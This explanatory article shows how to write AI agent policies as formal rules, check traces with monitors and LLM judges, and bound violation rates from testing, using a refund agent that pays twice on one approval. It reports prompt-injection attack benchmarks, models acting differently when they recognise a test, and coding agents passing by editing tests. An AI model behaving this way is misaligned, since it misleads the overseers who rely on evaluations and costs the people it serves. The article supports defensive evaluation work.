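Suppose an employee issues approval A7 for a $450 refund at 09:00, and the agent pays the refund at 10:00 and again nine seconds later, citing A7 both times. The first refund meets both requirements. The second is within the time limit but fails the single-use requirement, because an earlier refund cited A7. Without the single-use requirement, the agent could refund $450 any number of times before 09:00 the next day. Kekatos and colleagues give a rule without such a requirement, under which an agent may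 export data if someone consented within the last 24 hours. One consent can reasonably cover several exports.

The formula works only if the log records the approval behind each payment and lists the two payments as separate entries. If the approvals aren't recorded, the rule may be undecidable.

### Recorded runs replayed through a monitor

Runtime verification automatically checks a trace, live or stored, against formally written policies. Kekatos and colleagues tried it on runs that other researchers had recorded. They used MonPoly, an existing program that reads a log and reports each point where a policy is violated. Most of the runs came from two collections, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo tests agents against attackers who plant instructions in material that the agent reads. STAC contains 483 attacks that combine individually harmless tool calls into a harmful sequence.

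The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. A script sorted tool calls into these types by keywords in the tools' names.

In one STAC run, the agent searched a database, read a record, called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted something. The script dropped the first two calls because they only read data. That left an approval followed by a deletion, so MonPoly reported no violation. This is weak evidence that the deletion had been approved, because the script recognised the approval by the word "confirm" in the tool's name, and the rule accepted any earlier approval in the same run, whether or not it concerned that deletion. In another run, the agent sent data out with no approval anywhere in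 the log, and MonPoly reported a violation.

The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8%) and 1,354 of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on an agent running GPT-4o (70.1%). Two other monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of its method, flagged the same number of STAC attacks, so a fault in MonPoly is unlikely. But the rules also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). At that rate, a shop with 10,000 harmless cases a month would have about 2,900 of them to review. The researchers consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

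Most of the false alarms occurred because none of the 6,899 recorded AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval. In these runs, the user gives the task in one message and the agent then works alone. A rule that required an earlier approval therefore flagged every payment and outgoing email, including those the user had asked for. On banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

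The recordings also had no timestamps, so the rules could not use the age of an approval to tell proper actions from improper ones. The researchers could demonstrate time limits only on logs they wrote themselves. In one, consent given at hour 0 permits an export at hour 12 but not at hour 48.

Rules that used more of the history raised fewer false alarms. In two of the banking runs, the agent made the same three calls: it read the inbox, looked up past transactions and sent money. In the harmless run the money went to a supplier listed in those transactions, while in the attack it went to an account number that appeared only in an email. When the researchers changed the money rule to flag only transfers to payees absent from the account's records, alarms on harmless banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, and detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only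 25 harmless banking runs, but false alarms also fell for 20 of the 22 models whose runs the researchers checked, and rose for none.

The reliability of a rule of this kind depends on where its data comes from. Evidence that a payee is known or that an employee has approved a refund must come from the system that holds those records, not from text the agent reads, which an outsider may have written.

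### Twelve fields for a checkable trace

Kekatos and colleagues propose that each entry in a trace contain twelve fields. For the second $450 payment, the shop could fill them in like this:

| Field | Entry for the second payment |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 10:00:09 |
| actor | The refund agent |
| tool | The payment system |
| action | Pay a refund |
| object | The customer's case |
| recipient | The customer's card |
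| source | The order record that supplied the card details |
| approval_id | A7 |
| session_id | The number of this run |
| state_before | $450 refunded on this case |
| state_after | $900 refunded on this case |
| trust_domain | The shop's own systems |

A7 appears in two entries, so the reuse is easy to find. But none of the twelve fields records an amount, so a checker would have to calculate the $450 by subtracting one state from the other. A shop whose rules depend on a $200 limit should add an amount field.

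The researchers point out that the harness has this information when it calls a tool, so recording it adds little overhead. But an approval field stays empty if the agent never stops to ask. They also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tests whose policy requires the agent to get confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of those runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change.

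### Comparing a rule with the intention behind it

A formula can be free of errors and still differ from what the shop meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, Nvidia and several universities, requires the written policy and the formal one to give the same decision in every state the system can reach.

The refund formula does not always match what managers would allow. Suppose an employee approves $450, but the customer keeps an accessory and the agent pays $400. The formula forbids that payment because the amounts differ, but most managers would accept it. If the employee instead withdraws the approval after ten minutes, the formula still permits a payment that the manager would not. Someone who knows the business has to think of such cases.

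No program can reliably carry out the whole comparison, because ordinary language is ambiguous and any automatic reading of it will sometimes be wrong. Words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context that formal languages can't express. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) notes that people can often formalise a sentence correctly in more than one way. It also reports that two annotators did not always assign the same type of rule to a sentence. Their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

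*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a partial check. The method splits a policy into numbered requirements and checks that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. A model that has not seen the original text then translates each rule back into words, so that it can be compared with the policy. If the refund formula lacked its last part, the translation would be something like "every large refund needs an approval from the last 24 hours", and a reader could notice that the words "its own unused" were missing.

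Back-translation does not catch a wrong assumption about the data. If the rule refers to a tool called "refund" and the payment system calls it "issue_credit", the rule never applies and no error appears. In a similar case, Kekatos and colleagues' list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matched tools with "slack" in their names. The script therefore counted 595 ordinary calls as approvals, and each one suppressed later alarms in its run. Correcting this and a related error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. The shop can guard against such mistakes by replaying traces known to break each rule, starting with the double payment.

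### Translating instructions into Cedar

Since writing formal rules by hand is slow, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had language models do it. Their target was Cedar, a language that Amazon released for rules about who may do what. In Cedar, the shop's rule might be:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"pay_refund", resource)
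when { context.amount > 200 && !context.has_unused_approval };
```

This rule forbids any refund above $200 that lacks an unused approval. Cedar does not store earlier requests, so the harness has to work out whether an unused approval exists and pass the result to Cedar. The rule is easy to read because the harder logic is in the harness, which also needs checking.

In the researchers' system, one model drafts the rules and a conventional program checks them for faulty syntax, unknown names and contradictions. Other model calls then assess whether the rules match the original text. The process repeats with this feedback until the rules are good enough. Cedar also allows mathematical proofs about a set of rules, but a proof cannot show that the rules express what the shop intended.

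Mondl and colleagues tested their system on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that handle medical records. Hong and colleagues had created a policy of 88 rules for the benchmark and, by Mondl's account, had coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues report that their system covered more of the 88 but don't give a number. They also report how many recorded runs their Cedar rules would have blocked, after adding some rules copied from the earlier study's software. The runs below already had the hand-coded safeguards in place, and none violated the 23 rules.

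| Recorded runs | All runs blocked | Blocked among runs that tried to change a record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 167 of 300 (55.7%) | 85 of 86 (98.8%) |
| Prompts designed to cause violations | 42 of 49 (85.7%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |

The researchers take the additional blocks as evidence of wider coverage. That is plausible, but a single rule against changing any record would have scored at least as well on the runs that tried to change one. The researchers did not test whether an agent could still do its job under the rules. Across all their tests, the two rules that applied most often, 416 times each, both required the user's confirmation before a change, so some of the blocks may reflect confirmations missing from the recordings, as in AgentDojo.

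Two of the published rules can conflict, even though each is well formed. One, copied from the earlier software, forbids any order for a medical service that states a priority other than "stat", meaning urgent. The other, from the written policy, forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. When the user has not asked for urgency, an order that states any priority breaks one of the two rules. A search for rules that can never be satisfied would miss this conflict, because both rules allow orders with no stated priority and "stat" orders when the user has asked for urgency.

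### Language models as judges

Mondl and colleagues left out clauses that require interpretation, such as a ban on claiming success without verifying it. Sometimes a cruder rule can replace such a clause. Hong and colleagues suggest that "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it" could become a rule that blocks compensation tools until the user replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but the tools would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back". The alternative is to have a language model read the trace and judge it.

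The evidence for relying on such judges is poor. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), models judged 2,160 simulated customer-service runs. One judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was consistent but often wrong. It gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the runs. Im and a colleague reviewed 120 of the runs and found 11 in which the agent had made a change it should have refused. GPT-4.1-mini passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on what it was given to read.

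A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11 when it did not have the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the human reviewers considered entirely correct. On policy compliance, no automatic method agreed with the reviewers more often than labelling every run compliant would have. The reviewers agreed with one another on only 65% of runs at first, and on 74% after discussing their criteria. Im recommends turning each clause into a condition that code can check against events in the trace, and separating out the clauses that are open to interpretation.

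LLM judges may also apply a policy inconsistently. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether verdicts depended only on the agent's conduct and the substance of the policy. Four widely used models scored between 0.70, which the researchers call moderate reliability, and 0.03, which they consider essentially unsafe to rely on. A team that uses a judge should first compare its verdicts with human verdicts on the team's own cases, counting missed violations and false alarms separately.

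Judging stored traces also takes a lot of processing, because a model has to reread each one whenever the shop adds a policy. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, had a model read each trace once, without knowing the policies, and write a factual account of the agent's actions. A second model then checked each policy against that account alone. They compared this method with having the same model reread the full trace, using 900 traces and eight groups of policies. Their method was significantly more accurate for four groups, and accuracy did not differ significantly for the others. Checking eight policies on one collection of traces took about a fifth as much text processing as rereading, but checking a single policy took slightly more.

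The accounts worked badly for policies about the content of messages, and they sometimes left out details from long tool outputs or who had taken an action. A larger model that reread the full traces did better on policies that required counting orders or adding up amounts. Ordinary arithmetic on the ledger is enough to check whether refunds on a case exceed $450.

### Required actions

A specification must state what the agent has to do as well as what it must not do, because an agent that ignored every customer would never break a rule against improper payments. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formula **G**(tool_call ⇒ **X** verify_output), in which **G** means "always", ⇒ means "requires" and **X** means "at the next step". Under this rule, the agent must check the output immediately after every tool call.

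Most duties allow more time. The shop could require the agent to pay a refund or pass the case to an employee within 72 hours of accepting a return:

```
□ ∀c. accept(c) → ◇[0,72] ( paid(c) ∨ handed_over(c) )
```

Here ◇[0,72] means "at some point in the next 72 hours" and ∨ means "or". The rule needs a deadline because without one the agent could always pay later, so no trace, however long, would show a breach. A program that only permits or blocks tool calls can't enforce this rule, since there is no call to block. The shop needs an alarm that alerts a person when the time runs out.

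Im used a simple check that covers omissions by comparing whether a task called for a database change with whether one occurred. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, along with 13 runs that lacked a required change. But it would pass the double payment, because the case called for a refund and the agent made one, so rules about amounts and approvals are still needed.

Safeguards can cause omissions too. In one of the retail runs, an agent tried to make a legitimate change to an order, and a model checking its actions rejected the attempt five times because it found no confirmation that the order was still pending. The order's status was at character 950 of a tool's output, but the software passed on only the first 800 characters. The run ended without the change the customer had asked for, and a model judge marked the run as a pass.

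### Intentions that change during a task

A customer may ask for a replacement and then decide on a refund, or an employee may withdraw an approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats such changes as an unsolved difficulty for agents, because users add to their instructions as the work goes on. An ordinary phone app, by contrast, has a fairly fixed purpose, and its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance.

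The shop can handle many such changes by recording them as events, with the time and the person responsible, and judging each action by the instructions in force when the agent took it. To account for withdrawn approvals, the shop replaces "◆[0,24] approve(c,a,m)" in the refund formula with "¬withdraw(a) S[0,24] approve(c,a,m)", where S means "since". The formula now requires that an employee approved the refund within the last 24 hours and that nobody has withdrawn that approval since.

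The specification must also state who may change what. A customer can reduce a request from $450 to $300 or cancel it, but cannot raise the agent's $200 limit by writing that the manager has agreed. Raising the limit requires an entry from an authorised employee, dated before the payment. If the shop lowers the limit to $100 at noon, a $150 refund paid without approval at 11:00 still complied with the rules. An auditor can establish this only if the shop has kept the old rule and the time of the change.

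## How much a set of tests can show

The shop has written its refund rule as a formula, so it can run the agent on trial cases and have a program check every trace. If it runs 3,000 cases before release and finds no violation, that result only puts an upper limit on the violation rate, and the limit depends on several assumptions that often fail.

### The limit from clean runs

If the agent breaks the rule with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. An agent that breaks the rule 1% of the time would get through 300 runs cleanly only about 5% of the time. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test has a probability of exactly 5%:

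```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 3,000 clean runs, the limit is just under 0.1%. The shop handles 10,000 cases a month, so it could have about ten bad cases a month and still have had a 5% chance of a clean test.

One violation among the 3,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.16%, or 16 cases a month. The best single estimate would be 1 in 3,000, about three cases a month, but an agent with a much higher rate could also produce only one violation in 3,000 runs by chance. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the shop needs 29,956 clean runs, and to show that it is below 1 in a million, it needs about 3 million.

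The shop must also count only the runs that could break the rule. Only refunds above $200 need an approval, so small refunds can't break the approval rule. If 300 of the 3,000 test cases were large refunds, the upper limit on the failure rate for large refunds is about 1%.

### Repeats of the same case

Testers often write a modest number of scenarios and run each one many times. If the agent handles a scenario correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add less evidence than new scenarios would. A standard correction uses the correlation between runs of the same scenario, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always end the same way. For 100 scenarios with 30 runs each and a correlation of 0.5:

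```
effective runs = total runs / (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation)
               = 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 194
```

With 194 effective runs, the limit is about 1.5%, or roughly 150 cases a month instead of ten. The shop has to assume a value for the correlation, because a test without violations can't show whether violations cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops cautious ways to claim reliability when testers can't rule out clustering.

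Recent results suggest that 0.5 is not a pessimistic assumption. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and ran each question six times. The best performer, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If every try had been independent, with the same chance of success on every question, it would have answered about 91.5% of questions correctly four times out of four. The actual figure was 97.5%, because the model mostly failed the same few questions each time.

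The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the link between variants was much weaker. Among the top 12 models, the correlation within a group was only 0.09 to 0.20. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, and the other three accounted for 11 in total. A tester who had repeated only one of the other three would probably have missed the problem.

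So the shop would do better to write 30 variants of each scenario, changing the amounts, the order of events and the customer's wording, than to run one version 30 times. If that brought the correlation down to 0.2, the same 3,000 runs would count as about 441, and the limit would fall to 0.7%. The puzzles are single questions without tools, so an agent's runs may have a different correlation.

### Success once and success every time

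Kelly and colleagues were mainly interested in the difference between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. Suppose an agent handles a scenario properly in five of six runs. If the shop picks four of the six runs at random, at least one must be a success, but the probability that all four are is only one in three. A programmer who can discard bad drafts may care about the chance of at least one success, but a shop that can't easily recover its money needs to know the chance that every run succeeds.

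The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. With four tries at each variant, all five could solve at least one variant in every group. When they had to get all four variants in a group right on all four tries, they averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on this stricter measure.

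The researchers kept only questions that at least one model failed during development, so these are not failure rates for everyday work. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters little to an agent that reads orders as text. But the ranking problem applies to other kinds of work too. Two agents with similar scores on single tries can differ greatly in how often they get through a week without a mistake.

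### Violations the grader misses

The calculations so far assume that the grader catches every violation. If it catches only half, 3,000 clean results limit the rate of *detected* violations to 0.1% and the rate of all violations to 0.2%. To get the limit for all violations, the shop divides the limit for detected ones by the share that the grader catches. GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest grader in Im's customer-service study, caught at most one of the 11 forbidden changes. If the shop's grader caught one violation in 11, the limit would be about 1.1%. With a grader that caught half the violations and only the 194 effective runs, the limit would be about 3%, or 300 cases a month.

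The shop can test its grader by planting known violations among the traces. The formula for clean runs also applies here, so a grader that catches all 20 planted violations may still miss up to 14% of violations like them.

Kelly and colleagues had a second model audit the answers that their grader had marked wrong, and it flagged about 3% of them as possibly right or defensible. This is a sensible way to check whether a score is too low. Someone making a safety claim needs an audit of the runs that passed, because the concern is that the score is too high.

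Some runs end without a result. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of runs, and because the researchers counted refusals as failures, its score on the strictest measure fell from 67.4% to 63.0%. The choice of how to count such runs could do more harm in the shop's tests. If the harness crashes halfway through a refund, leaving that run out of the count could hide the kind of double payment the test is meant to find. After a crash, the shop should check the test ledger to see whether money moved.

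### Tests that differ from real use

Suppose the connection to the payment system times out in 2% of real cases but never during the tests. If the agent pays twice in one of every ten timeouts, the shop will have about 20 double payments a month, and no number of tests without timeouts would have revealed them. The formula bounds the violation rate only for cases like the ones tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that any prediction from testing requires test cases that are statistically representative of operational use. They added that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and work out its reliability in another.

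For language models, even small differences between test requests and real ones can matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary rewording of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The simplest remedy is to draw test cases at random from past refunds, then add rare conditions such as timeouts. The shop should report the added cases separately because they make up a different share of the tests than of real use.

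An agent needs fresh test runs after a change of model or prompt, and after a repair. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure.

A clean test result is weaker evidence if the shop kept changing the prompt until it got one. Suppose 14 versions of the agent each have a true violation rate of 0.1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 runs without a violation, so the chance that at least one passes is about even. If the shop reports only the passing version, it will state a limit that its evidence doesn't support. It should run the final version on fresh cases and report how many earlier versions failed.

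### Recognised tests and exploited scores

A model that can distinguish a test from real work may behave better in the test. Models' written reasoning has sometimes included remarks that a scenario looked artificial, and a refund test can contain many clues, such as a customer called Test User or a ledger with no other traffic. If the agent recognised 80% of the 3,000 cases as tests and behaved differently because of it, only the other 600 would be evidence about real use, and the limit would rise to 0.5%. The shop can't make this correction precisely, because a model may detect a test without its written reasoning showing it.

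Replaying real cases against a copy of the payment system removes some of the clues that the agent is being tested. Reviewers can also search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, if they have access to it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four AI companies gave METR, an evaluation group, access to their models' unedited reasoning. A shop that rents a model may see only a summary of that reasoning, or none of it.

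An agent can also get a good score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Coding agents have passed tests by editing them, or by writing code that recognises the test's inputs. If the shop scores its refund agent by customer satisfaction, paying a refund twice may well raise the score. A better measure is whether the ledger shows that the agent followed the rule, and the agent should not be able to alter the ledger.

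A model can exploit a test simply by having seen the answers before. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. The shop can hold back cases in the same way, and should stop counting a case as evidence once its developers have adjusted the prompt to handle it.

### Very low failure rates

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years.

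Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and assumed the trend would continue. They calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running for another thousand without one. For the refund agent, counting cases instead of hours, 3,000 runs without a failure would give a probability of only 23% that all of next month's 10,000 cases will be free of failures.

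Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, applies the formula above to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, the company would need about 8.8 billion miles.

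Running enough tests is much more practical for a refund agent than for a car or an aircraft. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. In their most favourable example, a system with one input a month, the expected testing time fell from a million years to 16 days. A refund case that takes three days of emails with a customer may take minutes to simulate, and the shop can run hundreds at once. At 20 cents a run, the 29,956 runs would cost about $6,000.

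Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They wrote that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test software and its grader mattered more. They also objected to readers who thought they had claimed that nobody could prove a system more reliable than a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence available about it.

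### What earlier evidence can add

The 3/n formula uses only the test results, not anything else the shop knows. Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a probability assigned before the test, and updates it with the results. This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but someone has to justify the prior.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) proposed a cautious way to use an assessor's prior belief. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that these cars are 100 times safer than human drivers". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. With that 90% belief, the 275 million miles in the RAND report drop to 69 million. If the assessor is only 10% confident that the cars are that safe, they rise to 476 million.

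The method gives comparable savings for the refund agent. Suppose the shop wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and is already 90% confident that it is below 1 in a million. It then needs about 7,500 clean runs rather than 29,956. If it starts out only 10% confident that the rate is below 1 in a million, it needs about 52,000. The shop might have good reason to start with high confidence if the payment system itself rejects any approval it has already used, especially if engineers have proved that this check always works.

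A supplier's reputation is a weaker reason. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, an observer with no other information should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten would give 92%, which seems high enough, but "success" here means that each earlier agent actually met the target. The supplier could hardly know that without having run the tests that the shop hopes to avoid.

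Under this method, if the shop states a belief only about the goal of 1 in a million, no number of clean runs will support a claim better than that.

Zhao and colleagues extended it to new versions. Suppose version A of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that version B is no worse, B needs about 19 million more. If the assessor is only 80% confident, B needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed. This is because the assessor began with a strong belief in A's design, but claims only that B is probably no worse than A. A team that replaces its agent's model every few months should therefore not expect old results to count for much, unless it has a good argument that the new model is at least as reliable.

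### Estimating failures too rare to see

To measure a failure that occurs once in 10 million runs, a tester using plain sampling has to run the agent many millions of times. Several recent methods try to make the failure more common during testing and then correct the estimate to account for the change.

Angell and colleagues showed that testing a model once on each request can miss most of the requests it will sometimes answer harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, using its most likely wording. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

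Their method, importance sampling, uses a copy of the model, altered by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely. The researchers collect the copy's answers and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the copy. Suppose an altered refund agent pays twice in 1 run out of 20, and the original agent was 500 times less likely to produce those runs. The estimated rate for the original is then 1/20 × 1/500, or 1 in 10,000. In the experiments, the method matched the results of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and could measure rates of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

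Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further by retraining the copy to produce the event. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, whose true probabilities they could work out independently. In the settings that were easiest to verify, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates for these events were within about a factor of 16 of the truth, so if the estimate was 1 in 100 million, the true probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 6 million to 1 in 1.6 billion.

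These methods usually give too low an estimate if the altered copy fails in only some of the ways the original can, and the samples may not reveal the error. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. It repeatedly shifts effort towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure, but it still needs a signal from inside the model to choose them.

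None of these methods is ready to certify the refund agent. The models in both importance-sampling studies are small and old, and the methods estimate the chance of a failure for one given input, but the shop has thousands of different customers. A shop that rents its model usually can't alter it or read its internal activity. Researchers also have to specify the failure in advance, so the methods don't measure the risk of losing money in a way nobody has thought of.

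### Staged release and live use

Real cases avoid several of these problems. They are representative by definition, at least until customers' habits change, and most come from different people, so they cluster less than repeated runs of one scenario. The agent also can't behave differently because it has recognised a test. But customers and the shop suffer the consequences of each failure.

A staged release limits the damage a fault can do. The shop could begin by letting the agent propose refunds while employees make the payments. It should record each proposal before an employee sees it, or the employee's judgment may affect the results. Next it could give the agent 1,000 of the month's 10,000 cases. Three clean months would then give the same upper limit on the failure rate as 3,000 clean tests, with less doubt about whether the cases were realistic. At full volume the agent would handle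 3,000 cases in nine days, but a serious fault could do ten times as much damage before anyone noticed.

The shop should decide beforehand what will make it stop. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 cases is about 10%, so one violation may be bad luck, though it deserves an investigation. The chance of two or more is about 0.5%, so if the shop sees two, it should conclude that the agent is probably worse than it had thought.

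Live evidence depends on noticing failures. Customers complain when a refund is too small, but few report being paid twice. A violation rate based on complaints would miss the fault in the example, so the shop needs to match every payment against its approval. It also needs to count every case, including the uneventful ones. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, points out that companies must report self-driving car crashes to the US government but not the miles the cars drive, so the official data alone can't give a crash rate.

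Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, does publish its mileage and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. By the end of 2025, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver. Even if nobody had died in a crash over that distance, the RAND formula would give only about 84% confidence that its cars match the human death rate. The same mileage provides a great deal of evidence about less serious crashes, which are far more common.

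The shop has to make its first decision on tests and prior evidence, because live records don't exist yet. The RAND report estimated that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called that figure "just silly", because it assumed 100 cars, and 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the report was about whether to allow the cars on the road in large numbers, not whether cars already on the road have proved safe. He noted that most types of airliner turn out to have low accident rates, but the regulator has to decide whether a *new* type will be one of the rare bad ones. The shop can accept more risk than an aviation regulator, since a duplicate refund loses money but doesn't endanger lives.

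### What a test report must state

Without details of the test, readers can't tell whether "0 violations in 3,000 runs" came from a careful test or a nearly worthless one. Even the definition of failure can change the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of uses by the failure rate to calculate expected failures, and does this for three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts failures to refuse and gibberish.

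Readers also need to know who controlled the results. METR discloses that the companies in its assessment could withdraw without any public notice until they had approved the use of their private information, and that it noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. An outside reviewer can discount for such terms only if the report mentions them. For the refund agent, a usable report would contain entries like these:

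| What to state | Example entry |
|---|---|
| The versions of the model, prompt, tools and harness | All four version numbers, with no changes since the test |
| The policy and the definition of a violation | Two transfers on one approval count as a violation, even if the shop recovers the money. |
| The source of the cases and known omissions | 100 scenarios based on last year's large refunds, with no connection timeouts |
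| Scenarios, repeats and assumed correlation | 100 scenarios, 30 runs each, correlation 0.5 |
| Violations and unfinished runs | No violations. Twelve runs crashed, and the test ledger shows no duplicate payment in any of them. |
| The grader's record on known violations | It caught 20 of 20 planted violations. |
| The limit, its confidence level and the method | Below 1.5% at 95% confidence, from 194 effective runs, if the grader misses nothing |
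| Any prior belief and the reasons for it | None used |
| Earlier attempts and exposure of the cases | Two earlier prompts failed. The testers wrote new cases for the final version. |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | Reviewers read the reasoning in 200 runs and found three remarks about testing. |
| Who ran the test and who could withhold results | The supplier ran it, and the shop received every trace. |

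## What a formal proof establishes and what it assumes

A formal proof can rule out a violation in every case that a mathematical model allows, including cases nobody thought to test, and a computer can check each step of the argument. But the proof is about the model, and somebody still has to show that the real payment system behaves in the same way. Testing exercises the real software, bugs included, but it samples only a few of the possible runs, so even 3,000 clean runs can't rule out a violation in the next one.

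Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, separates four levels in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: a property that should always hold, a precise description of what the system does, the code that does it, and reality. For the shop, the property is one payment per approval, and reality is the balance in the customer's bank account. Many proofs show that the system as described has the property, and some also cover the code, but any conclusion about the bank balance requires further assumptions.

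### One approval, one payment

Suppose the shop puts a gate, a small ordinary program, between the agent and the payment service. The gate keeps a list of used approvals and a ledger of payments, and follows one rule:

```
On a request to pay amount m on approval a, in one indivisible step:
    if a is a genuine approval and a is not in USED:
        add a to USED
        add (a, m) to LEDGER and send the money
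    otherwise:
        change nothing
```

The shop wants to prove that no approval ever appears twice in the ledger, no matter which requests arrive or in what order. The usual method is induction. If a statement is true at the start, and no single step can make it false, it stays true after any number of steps. A statement like this is called an invariant.

"No approval appears twice" is too weak to prove by itself. Imagine that the ledger contains a payment on approval A7 but A7 is missing from the used list. No approval appears twice yet, but the gate would pay the next request that cites A7. In fact the gate never gets into this state, and the proof has to include that fact. So the shop proves two statements together:

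1. Every approval in the ledger is also in the used list.
2. No approval appears twice in the ledger.

At the start the ledger is empty, so both statements are true. Suppose both are true and a request arrives citing A7. If the gate refuses it, nothing changes. If the gate pays, A7 was not in the used list, so by statement 1 it was not in the ledger either. The new entry is therefore the only one for A7, so statement 2 is still true. The gate also adds A7 to the used list, so statement 1 is still true. As long as nothing else alters the two records, both statements will always be true.

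In the shop's double payment, the second request cited A7 nine seconds after the first. This gate would have refused it, whether the model had asked for the money again or the harness had resent the request after a timeout. The proof does not depend on the language model, so unlike the test results, it remains valid when the shop switches to a new one.

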